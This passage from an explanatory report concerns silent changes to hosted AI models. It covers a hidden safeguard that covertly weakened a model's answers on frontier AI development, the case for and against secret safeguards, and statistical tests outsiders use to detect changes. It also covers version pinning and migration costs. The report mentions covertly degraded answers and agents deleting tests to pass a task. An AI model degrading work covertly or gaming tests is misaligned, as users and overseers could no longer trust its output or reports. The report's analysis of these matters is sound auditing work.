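| Cybersecurity | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 |
| Biology and chemistry | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 | Visible fallback to Opus 5 |
| Distillation | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 | Blocked, with no fallback if the request tries to extract the model's reasoning |
| Frontier AI development | Hidden weakening of Fable 5's answer | Visible fallback to Opus 5 |

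App users now see the same kind of notice as Claude Code users, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, search results and Claude's memory of past conversations can trigger a switch, as files in a repository can. Users who turn off automatic switching can reword the request or send it to a weaker model themselves.

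When a request is blocked, the API by default returns a refusal with no substitute answer. The response carries status code 200, which normally means success, so a program that checks only for errors could miss the refusal. A refusal can include a category, such as "frontier_llm", but according to Anthropic's developer documentation some do not. Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets evaluators either record a refusal or retry the request on a specified model.

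Other models now have both the restrictions and the labels. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 has a similar classifier for frontier AI development and visibly falls back to Opus 5 when the classifier is triggered.

### When a safeguard might stay secret

Not telling users when a safeguard is triggered is easiest to defend when the possible harm is catastrophic, a notice would help an attacker, and a mistake would do little harm to an innocent user. The frontier-development safeguard met these conditions poorly. Anthropic was unsure how severe the risk was, and subtly weakened training code can waste weeks of work and a lot of computing. Secrecy would be much easier to defend for requests for help with a biological weapon, yet Anthropic used visible fallbacks for those from the start.

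Secrecy may also have worked least well against its main targets. A large rival laboratory can run the code it receives, measure the result and compare it with the work of its own engineers. A student or a small research group would find that much harder. (OpenAI's unlabelled routing of sensitive conversations in ChatGPT had a different rationale, since a label there might itself upset the user.)

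Charging for refused requests can also make safeguards harder to probe. Anthropic now charges for some requests that it refuses before producing any output, including those about biology and frontier AI development, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Someone who tests twenty wordings then pays even if all of them fail, but innocent users also pay for mistaken refusals. Anthropic limits the charge to the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, and by September frontier AI development was one of them. That weakens the case for having hidden the safeguard, though by then Anthropic had spent three months with the chance to improve the visible version.

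Mowshowitz fairly pointed out in Anthropic's defence that every AI company suppresses some outputs through training, and users can't see that either. But training affects everyone who uses the model, so outside testers can measure its effects. A safeguard that acts only on flagged requests can spoil a customer's work without changing a tester's results.

A provider can keep individual triggers secret and still disclose that a safeguard exists, which subjects it covers, when it changed, and whether it blocks answers or weakens them. Anthropic had published most of this at launch, but deep in a very long document. It had not published an error rate. The 0.03% figure counted all affected traffic, whether or not the intervention was warranted. At that rate, the safeguard would affect about 300 requests in a million, and users needed to know how many of those were harmless.

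That number is especially hard to trust when the safeguard is hidden, because people who don't know they were flagged can't report a mistake. Outside testers could help by running a large set of harmless requests and publishing the share that the safeguard affects, without revealing which ones. Government researchers already have similar access to test Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards.

A provider can also admit that it has withheld help without giving its reasons. Claude should do this under its constitution, and the API does it when it returns a refusal without a category. An attacker still gets a signal, but the researcher with the slow training code would know that the idea had not yet been tested fairly.

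## How outsiders can test whether a model has changed

Users suspected hidden changes in AI models long before Fable 5. In the summer of 2023, many were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had become worse, and a study seemed to confirm it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. In one test of 500 prime numbers, GPT-4 recognized 97.6% as prime in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

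In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a test of whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers had used only primes. When they added 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. Both versions were mostly guessing, and only their usual guess had changed. The test therefore showed a change in behaviour, which fine-tuning often causes, but gave no evidence that GPT-4 had lost an ability.

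Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. This does not fully answer the objection, because about two thirds of the composites in their range are even or end in 5. Someone who called those composite and everything else prime would score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed such easy cases, so the two results are compatible.

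A second task gives better evidence that the model had lost a useful ability. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the "happy numbers" in a short interval (a number is happy if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits leads to 1). Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and the average answer shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10. The June version had stopped working step by step, even though the prompt asked it to. A different prompt might still have worked, but as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, that is little help to someone whose product relied on the old prompt.

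The study compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered separately, so everyone knew they were different. Finding a change behind a single name is harder. *ChatLog* (2023), an early attempt, recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks every month and, for some, every day.

### The question as a hypothesis test

A model can give many answers to the same prompt, each with its own probability. An outsider therefore has to compare two distributions of answers using samples from each. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the problem in this form. Let *P* be the reference distribution, such as last month's service, and *Q* the distribution today. The hypothesis to test is

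$$H_0:\; P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$$

for the chosen prompts *x* and all answers *y*. A test can go wrong by raising a false alarm when nothing has changed or by missing a real change. Testers usually fix the false-alarm rate in advance, often at 5%, and then look for the test with the most power, which is the probability of detecting a real change.

### Why identical requests get different answers

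Most of the variation in a model's answers to the same prompt comes from sampling. Setting the temperature to zero removes that randomness, so the answers should be identical, but in practice they often differ.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it gets 1,234 and rounds to 1,230, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,238 and rounds to 1,240. A language model performs a huge number of such sums, and although it keeps more digits, the order of addition can still change the result.

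The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is, because providers process several customers' requests together in a batch and the software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason a user can't reproduce an answer at temperature zero. The same multiplication repeated 1,000 times on one chip gave exactly the same result each time, which counts against the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

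The lab asked a Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab replaced the software with versions that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, a program for serving models.

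Rounding matters only when two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The most likely token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, and all 62 were among the 4.3% of positions where the top two scores were closest. But these rare changes add up over a long answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere between the two conditions.

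The number format also makes a large difference. In another run, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 changed tokens with the coarser of two common 16-bit formats, 45 with the finer one and none with 32-bit numbers, which need about twice the memory and computation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports the same ranking of formats across different types and numbers of GPUs. A provider that moves a model to new chips can therefore change some answers without changing the weights.

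A single changed answer is almost no evidence that a model has changed, even at temperature zero. Getting the same answer again can also mislead. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching had no effect on inputs of 512 tokens, but batches of 8 or 16 changed the scores at more than half of the positions in inputs of 384 tokens. A developer who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the service was perfectly repeatable.

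### How many runs it takes to see a small decline

The most direct test is to give the model the same kind of work in two periods and compare success rates. If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent runs needed in each period is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The two *z* values come from the normal distribution. They are 1.96 for a false-alarm rate of 5% and 0.84 for a power of 80%. For a fall from 60% to 57%, this gives

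$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2 \times (0.24+0.2451)}{0.03^2} \approx 4{,}200$$

That is about 8,400 runs in total, which would cost $4,200 if each run were a 50-cent coding job. Larger declines are much cheaper to detect, because doubling the difference cuts the number of runs needed to roughly a quarter.

| Fall in success rate | Runs needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 60% to 59% | 38,000 |
| 60% to 57% | 4,200 |
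| 60% to 50% | 385 |
| 60% to 30% | 40 |

Using the same tasks in both periods helps because differences in task difficulty cancel out. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks 90% of the time and at the other half 30% of the time, and both rates fall by three percentage points, about 2,700 runs per period are enough to detect the change. But the result applies only to those tasks.

The runs also have to be independent, which is hard for outsiders to guarantee. With the sticky routing of August 2025, which tended to send follow-up requests to the same server, a thousand requests from one session might have sampled little more than one routing decision.

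### Users' impressions and daily trackers

A programmer who gives an agent 20 jobs a day would need about seven months before the change and seven months after it to collect 4,200 runs for each period. At a 60% success rate, the agent completes 12 of the 20 jobs on average, and a decline to 57% means about one more failure every two days. Even if nothing changes, about one day in four brings fewer than 10 successes or more than 14, so people can notice a collapse in daily work but not a three-point decline.

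Users' standards may also change. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that GPT-4's users were noticing more of its flaws now that the novelty had worn off, though he also complained that OpenAI gave developers no proper release notes. Logs are better evidence than memory, but the audit of Laurenzo's team showed that they can make it hard to separate a change in the tool from a change in the work.

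Public trackers avoid both problems by running the same benchmark every day, but their samples are small. A tracker that runs 50 independent tasks a day has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on each daily score, and pooling a week's results only reduces it to about 5 points. Testing daily at the 5% significance level also produces about 18 false alarms a year on a service that never changes, and people are likely to share the days with dramatic results.

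DailyBench tested five models four times a day in 2025 but ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have therefore looked for tests that learn more from each answer than whether it was right.

### Comparing the text of answers

The test that Gao and colleagues recommend measures how similar the answers are. For two answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. Call this count *k*. The test then compares answers within each period and between periods:

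$$\text{MMD} = \overline{k}_{\text{old, old}} + \overline{k}_{\text{new, new}} - 2\,\overline{k}_{\text{old, new}}$$

Suppose two old answers match in 30 positions on average, and so do two new ones, but an old and a new answer match in only 20. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is then 30 + 30 − (2 × 20) = 20. If the model had not changed, the MMD would be close to zero.

To check whether a value of 20 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculates the value each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 20 or more, the tester reports a change.

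In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It could also detect fine-tuning on a different kind of task from those in the prompts, which suggests that a few general prompts can reveal changes aimed at other tasks.

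In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial endpoints (each a Llama model offered by one provider) with the weights Meta had released, and flagged 11 as different. Outsiders don't have the weights of a closed model such as Claude, so they have to compare the service's current answers with answers they saved before the suspected change.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, were concerned that a dishonest provider could recognize repeated test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Their test sends each prompt to the provider only once and uses ordinary questions from real conversations:

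1. The tester gets one answer from the provider and 100 from a trusted copy of the model on their own hardware.
2. The trusted copy scores all 101 answers by how highly it ranked each of their tokens.
3. The tester notes where the provider's answer falls among the other 100.

If the models are the same, the provider's answer is equally likely to fall at any percentile. Over 100 prompts, the percentiles should be spread evenly, which a statistical test can check. If 40 of them fell in the top tenth, the models would probably be different.

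Zhu and colleagues mixed answers from altered models into genuine ones, in proportions from 0% to 100%, and averaged their test's power (its chance of detecting a change) over all the proportions. The average power was between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit quantization and at least 0.85 for hidden instructions to ignore safety rules. The test mostly missed 8-bit quantization, with an average power of 0.05 to 0.13. This could be because the test is weak or because 8-bit versions behave almost like the original.

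### Watching a single token

Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These contain far more information than the sampled token alone. If a token's probability falls from 60% to 57%, detecting the change from text takes thousands of samples, but detecting it from log probabilities takes only enough to average out the rounding noise.

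Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the leading tokens. They average each token's values over two periods and calculate

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\bar a_i - \bar b_i\right|$$

where *ā*ᵢ and *b̄*ᵢ are the averages for token *i* and *m* is the number of tokens. Shuffling the labels again shows how large *S* can get by chance.

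The method is very sensitive because most changes to a model alter nearly all of its calculations, including those for "x". In tests on 290 altered versions of five small models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

Chauvin and colleagues used it to monitor 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected more stability. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which they tracked for a combined 6.9 years. At the average rate for all providers, they would have found about six. This is fairly good evidence that those OpenAI models were stable on the API, but it doesn't cover ChatGPT or Codex.

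The method's main limitation is that it needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. Providers can also make it more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. The method uses border inputs, which are prompts where the two top-scoring candidates for the first token of the answer are nearly tied. By the sampling formula from the first section, a lead of 0.01 in score makes a token 1% more likely than its rival at a temperature of 1, but about 22,000 times as likely at a temperature of 0.001. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the model can therefore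 turn a mixture of two answers into the same answer every time.

A tester can easily find suitable prompts by sending many short random ones three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They then send five of these prompts 50 times each to record the normal mix of answers, and later send each of the five three more times to check for a change.

Three repeats are so few that, if two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will match 25% of the time by chance. The method combines five prompts because the chance of this happening with all of them is only about 0.1%. On live services, Chauvin and colleagues also required a shift to last at least four days.

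Researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified eight changes. One matches an entry in the public changelog of the host Together AI, which on 29 January redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one with twice as many weights. This confirmation is valuable because tests on live services usually have no known correct answer to check the results against.

The method partly depends on the rounding noise that makes other tests difficult, since exact ties should almost never occur. If a provider made its serving fully deterministic, many border inputs would probably disappear. But users would then have a better test, because a single changed answer at temperature zero would prove that something in the system had changed.

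This method is also hard to use on the newest closed models. The tester has to see the model's first word, which is impossible if the service hides the model's reasoning. The newest version of Anthropic's API also rejects requests that set a temperature. Chauvin and colleagues left out endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so their study provides little evidence about the most expensive models.

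### Finding a few substituted answers

A provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this case in *API-TAIL*. They point out that honest hosts also serve the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, so a strict comparison with one reference can wrongly flag them.

Their test runs the claimed model on the tester's own hardware and measures how surprising it finds each answer. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. For a whole answer, the score is

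$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where *s*ₜ is the surprisal of token *t*, and *H*ₜ and *σ*ₜ² are the average and variance that the model itself would expect at that point. If an answer has a total surprisal of 60 where the model expects 40, give or take 5, its score is 4.

The test first adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores of all the answers balance around zero. This removes most of the effect of an honest host's settings, which tend to shift every answer. The test then counts the answers that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if the count among 200 answers exceeds a limit, which ranges from five to eight depending on the model and the type of request.

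When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The test had the most difficulty detecting an older release of the same model, and in one setting with long answers it never detected that release when it wrote 10% of the answers. Mei and colleagues also set the alarm thresholds of the two text tests described above to tolerate the same range of honest settings. With those thresholds, the text tests detected nothing in the cases compared.

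API-TAIL is designed to tolerate some quantization and many changes in settings, but users may want to know about those changes, so that comparison doesn't make it the better test for silent changes in general. Someone who suspects a new system prompt or lower precision needs a test that detects them.

The table compares what each test requires and how it performed. Costs are for API use unless stated otherwise.

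| Test | Access needed | Queries and cost | Live services flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text, plus open weights or saved earlier answers | 200 to 250 answers for one comparison; under $1 | 11 of 31 endpoints | Set to at most 1% per comparison |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text and open weights | 100 answers, plus 10,000 generated locally | 2 of 4 endpoints | 6% to 9% when the same model ran on another type of GPU |
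| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | One token an hour; $0.14 a year | 29 of 189 endpoints, with 37 suspected changes | Unknown on live services |
| Border inputs | Text, very low temperature, visible first word | 15 short answers per check; about $0.52 a year if hourly | 8 of 53 endpoints | Unknown on live services |
| API-TAIL | Text and open weights | 200 answers; under $0.16, plus 2 to 8 minutes on a GPU | Tested mainly on simulated mixtures | At most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints |

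### What an alarm leaves unexplained

None of these tests measures harm. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relation between the distance separating two services' answers and the difference in their scores on a programming test. The distance explained about 39% of the variation. Zhu and colleagues found a host that failed model equality testing every time because it left out a space at the start of each answer. When they put the space back, it failed only 21% of the time. Most people would never notice the missing space, though it might matter to a developer whose program expects an exact format.

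A test that signals a change doesn't identify the cause, and asking the provider may not help. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes in 2025, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. One of these, Nebius, added that it made changes regularly.

A test that finds no change is also only weak evidence that the model is the same. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used model equality testing on unofficial resellers of well-known models. They warned that a pass does not certify that a reseller is serving the model it claims to, because the result covers only the samples tested. At the start of the August 2025 routing fault, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, so a check of 15 independent requests would have had an 11% chance of including at least one of them. Fable 5's hidden safeguard would have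 been even harder to find, because a prompt such as "x" would not have triggered it.

Outsiders mostly can't run these tests on subscription apps such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, because the tests require sending exactly the same input many times and the provider controls part of the input. Testing the API instead can give the wrong answer about the app. In spring 2026, for example, an API test would probably have found no change, although Claude Code had become worse for many people.

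### A firm's own regression tests

A firm can detect some changes with regression tests, which repeat known tasks to check that they still work. These tests measure harm directly because the firm chooses tasks that matter to it. The firm can also run them through the whole product, including the harness.

For the auth.ts job, the firm would save a copy of the project with its three failing tests and have the agent repair that copy each time. After each run, it would record whether the code works, whether the agent deleted any tests, how many files it read before editing and how many tokens it used, then compare these results with earlier runs. Comparing the wording of the agent's answers would be useless, because rounding and sampling change it even when the model hasn't changed.

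Forty such tasks, run ten times each, make 400 runs. By the formula above, that is about enough to detect a fall from 60% to 50%, but far too few to detect a fall to 57%. A firm should decide beforehand how large a decline would make it act, and pay for enough runs to detect it. It should also limit the number of measures that can raise an alarm. If it checks 20 measures every week at the 5% significance level, it will get about one false alarm a week.

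Chauvin and colleagues suggest using log-probability tracking to decide when to run more expensive tests. An hourly check costs almost nothing, and an alarm triggers a closer investigation. The firm still needs to run its own tasks on a regular schedule, because log-probability tracking would not detect a fault in the harness.

Regression tests can also narrow down the cause if the firm changes one layer at a time. Suppose the success rate falls in the same week that Claude Code updates itself. The firm can run the tasks on the old and new versions of the program with the same model ID and effort setting, alternating between versions so that both run under similar server loads. If only the new version does worse, the update is the likely cause. If both do worse than last month, the firm can try the same model through another cloud platform. In August 2025, that comparison would have pointed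 to Anthropic's own servers.

This works only if the firm saved results from before the decline and can still run the old version. The firm also needs to replace its test tasks from time to time, because a suite that the agent always passes can't show improvement and may miss a decline on harder work. It has to run each new task many times on the current service before using it to judge the next change.

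## What a pinned model version guarantees

A firm can compare an old version of a model with a new one only while the provider keeps the old version running unchanged. Providers that sell access by model ID promise to do this for a limited time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all make some form of this promise, but they differ on which names stay fixed and on what happens when they retire a version.

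### Three sets of terms

Anthropic does not change the weights or configuration behind a model ID, and gives an updated model a new ID. According to its *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Its five retirement announcements for public models in 2026 gave 60 to 62 days' notice, whereas those for Claude 2 and Opus 3 in 2025 gave about six months. Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each current model, generally a year after release. Opus 4.1 lasted exactly one year from the date in its ID.

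OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialized variants and image models, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Yet on 14 October 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions from the API on 14 January 2027, three months later. It gave no reason for the shorter period, and someone on OpenAI's developer forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice". Still, some OpenAI versions have stayed available much longer than Anthropic's. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, for example, remained on the API until October 2026.

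Google's terms are looser. In a Hacker News exchange with mijoharas, another developer quoted Google's note that the shutdown dates it lists are the earliest possible and that it will announce the exact date in advance. The note gives no minimum notice period.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed names | Every model ID, with or without a date | Snapshots, some without a date | Specific version names, until Google redirects them |
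| Names that move | Short names of models before the 4.6 generation, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5` | Aliases such as `chat-latest` | Aliases such as `gemini-flash-latest` |
| Minimum notice | 60 days | 6 months, 3 months or about 2 weeks | No stated minimum |
| Requests after retirement | Fail | Fail | Fail, or go to a newer model |

These terms bind only the provider's own service. Amazon Bedrock, for instance, sets its own retirement dates for Claude. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave Copilot users 25 days' notice that the coding assistant would stop offering the model on 1 June, more than seven months before OpenAI's shutdown date.

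### The complaint that Anthropic had ended pinning

In May 2026 a Hacker News user called baobabKoodaa posted that Anthropic no longer let developers pin a specific model version. PulseAugur, a news aggregator, summarized the complaints as being that applications behaved unpredictably and that Sonnet 4.6 formatted text more rigidly and imitated writing styles less well than its predecessor. MindTickleBytes' *Yesterday's AI vs. Today's AI*, a machine-written retelling, went further, claiming that Anthropic could now change the model behind a name at any time.

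The evidence for this belief was that the IDs no longer included dates. Sonnet 4.5 had the ID `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, while its successor was `claude-sonnet-4-6`. Anthropic calls the belief a "common misconception" and explains that from the 4.6 generation on, the undated ID is the fixed version. Willison had already reported in 2024, in *Anthropic release notes*, that the company promised to change a model's identifier after any update to it.

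So the complaint was wrong about the policy, but the mistake was easy to make. The names `claude-sonnet-4-5` and `claude-sonnet-4-6` look alike, but only the first is an alias, which Anthropic could point at a newer snapshot. Some of the anger was probably about Sonnet 4.6 itself, which would feel different from Sonnet 4.5 even if Anthropic never changed either model.

MindTickleBytes recommended OpenAI's dated names as the safer alternative. Two months later, OpenAI dropped the dates too. In the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice*, a user's list of available models has dated IDs up to GPT-5.5 and undated ones from GPT-5.6. OpenAI says snapshots let developers "lock in a specific version of the model", but the only snapshot listed on its *GPT-6 Astra* page is `gpt-6-astra`. Listing the name as a snapshot implies that it refers to a fixed version, though Anthropic's explanation is more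 explicit.

### Google's redirected Gemini versions

A date in a model's name does not by itself guarantee that users will keep getting that version. In May 2025 developers reported that Google was answering requests for one dated version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a newer one, and Google's changelog confirms it. On 6 May Google released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06` and announced that `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` "will automatically point to the new version". Google described the new model as better at code and function calling (asking other software to do something). It gave no reason for withdrawing the old one, which had been available under that name for only a month.

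Google named the version and the date, so the change was not silent for developers, even under Abraham and Bucknall's stricter definition, but they could not refuse it. People who used the Gemini app had less warning, because 9to5Google (2025) reported that the app did not signal the update.

On 26 June Google redirected both preview names again, to the finished `gemini-2.5-pro`, and later scheduled the names for shutdown on 2 December. A program that requested the March version throughout could therefore have used three different models without any change to its code.

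In October 2026 Google also redirected requests for a generally available model. It could reasonably say that developers should expect previews like these to change, but that defence does not cover this case. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been generally available since 13 August, with an introductory price that was to last until the end of the year. On 8 October, eight weeks after its release, Google deprecated it and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash and now sends requests for that model to 3.6. The changelog has no earlier warning of either redirect.

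Google handles retirement differently on its cloud platform, where a request for a retired model typically returns an error. The customer's product stops working, but nobody mistakes the new model for the old one. The redirect is probably better for a hobby project, but a company that has tested its software with one version would usually want the error, ideally after a long warning.

### What can change under a fixed ID

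Anthropic says its promise does not cover the infrastructure around the model, which can still change and "includes components such as the request router, safety classifiers, and sampling logic". According to the company, these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. The server faults of August 2025 were in the router and the sampling software, so they fell outside the promise, although their effects were not minor for the people affected.

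OpenAI's changelog lists several changes to models whose names stayed the same. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by optimizing its serving software, and said the weights were unchanged. In March it fixed a small fault in how GPT-5.4 read images. In September it fixed a more serious one in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three days after their release, and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. A firm that had recorded its baseline on the first day would have been comparing later results with those of a faulty version.

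OpenAI announced these repairs, and most customers would want them, but they show that a pinned version covers only part of what a developer tests. FINOS warns banks and other financial firms that output can vary even with a pinned version, and that relying entirely on the provider's evaluations leaves the provider responsible for consistency.

ChatGPT users can choose a model and a thinking level by name, but neither choice pins the model's behavior. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI lowered the "Standard" and "Light" thinking times of GPT-5.2 and accidentally lowered "Extended" as well. It restored Extended on 4 February, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, so users who chose that setting got less thinking time than before for 25 days.

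### Apple's local model

Running a model on one's own device does not necessarily keep it from changing. Apple builds a language model into its operating systems, and other companies' apps can use it without sending anything to a server. In the developer forum thread *For Model Control & Metadata*, someone asked how to pin an app to one version of this model and how often Apple updates the weights. An Apple engineer replied that there was currently no way to pin it. The model changes with operating system updates, and Apple advises developers to run evaluations to check whether their prompts still work. The engineer did not say how often Apple updates the model.

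An app developer who relies on the model built into an iPhone has less control over its version than a customer who requests Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic's servers. Pinning depends on who can replace the weights, and on an iPhone Apple can. The phone's owner can postpone an update and go without its security fixes, but the developer can't make that choice for them. An app with many users may also have to work with several versions of the model at once, because people update at different times.

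### The bill for moving to Opus 4.7

Every pin on a hosted model eventually ends, and moving to a newer version can cost more even if the price per token stays the same. Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, has the same prices as Opus 4.6, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. But Anthropic warned that its new tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, could produce between 1.0 and 1.35 times as many tokens from the same input, depending on the type of content. The model also generates more reasoning at higher effort levels, which adds output tokens.

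Suppose a firm runs 10,000 jobs like the auth.ts repair each month, and each uses 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. On Opus 4.6 a job costs 75 cents. (This ignores caching, which would lower every figure, and assumes that the tokenizer affects the output as much as the input.)

| Case | Input tokens | Output tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 1,000 million | 100 million | $7,500 |
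| Opus 4.7, tokenizer makes no difference | 1,000 million | 100 million | $7,500 |
| Opus 4.7, 1.35 times the tokens | 1,350 million | 135 million | $10,125 |
| The same, with 20% more output from longer thinking | 1,350 million | 162 million | $10,800 |

In the last case the firm pays 44% more, even though the price per token is unchanged. The increase would disappear if the new model needed sufficiently less text to finish each job. It would have to use about 26% less just to offset the tokenizer's worst case. Anthropic says the net effect was favourable in its own coding evaluation, but cautions that the test may not represent interactive work and recommends measuring real traffic.

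The firm also has to check that the new model does the work as well as the old one. Under the formula for success rates in the previous section, detecting a drop from 60% to 50% takes about 385 runs on each version, which would cost around $680 at these prices (using the 1.35 figure). Detecting a drop from 60% to 57% takes 4,200 runs on each version and would cost about $7,400, roughly a month's bill.

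Some software needs rewriting too. Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally than earlier models, so Anthropic advised customers to retune prompts that relied on looser interpretation. It also rejects any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a value other than the default. A program that always sends a temperature of zero would get an error until someone removed the setting. Anthropic suggests guiding the model through the prompt instead. Google deprecated these settings in July 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepts neither a custom temperature nor requests for log probabilities, which rules out some of the cheapest tests for hidden changes.

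Customers who have fine-tuned a model (trained it further on their own examples) can lose more. In April 2026 OpenAI announced the shutdown of 29 model names, along with fine-tuned versions of several of them, "to improve reliability and simplify model selection". One user in the *Deprecation notice* thread replied that many people had spent disproportionate amounts of time adjusting these models to their needs. Another threatened to move to Mistral, Chinese or open-source models instead of fine-tuning with OpenAI again. That user may be unable to fine-tune with OpenAI again anyway, because on 6 January 2027 it will stop letting existing customers start new fine-tuning jobs through its self-serve platform.

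### Research on models that no longer run

Researchers need fixed versions so that others can repeat their experiments. The best-known example of losing such versions is the retirement of OpenAI's old Codex models, which wrote program code and share only a name with today's coding agent. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists their retirement under 20 March 2023, with a shutdown date of 23 March. Three days is hardly enough time to finish an experiment, let alone have another group check it. One of the models, code-davinci-002, appears again in a July list with a shutdown in January 2024, so OpenAI seems to have kept it running in some form.

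When a company retires a hosted model version, outside researchers can no longer run new tests on it. In the dispute over whether GPT-4 had got worse in 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor could check their objection to the prime-number test by asking the March and June versions new questions, because OpenAI still offered both. OpenAI retired the March version in March 2026 and the June version that October, so nobody outside the company could run the same check today.

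Saved answers only partly substitute for a retired model version. They let other people check how a study scored its results, but not how the model would have answered a different question. In October 2026 someone on OpenAI's forum asked for archived outputs from a retired version of GPT-3.5, and a month later the post had no replies.

Anthropic lists the loss of models for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of its retirement policy. A model that is available for little more than a year can easily be retired between the start of a study and its publication.

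### Medical devices and change control plans

Regulated products also need stability because changing them can require another regulatory review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software, before they go on sale, and normally requires a new application for a significant change. Since December 2022, US law has let a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

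The FDA's final guidance for devices with AI, issued in December 2024, asks for three things:

1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including the results they must achieve.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks.

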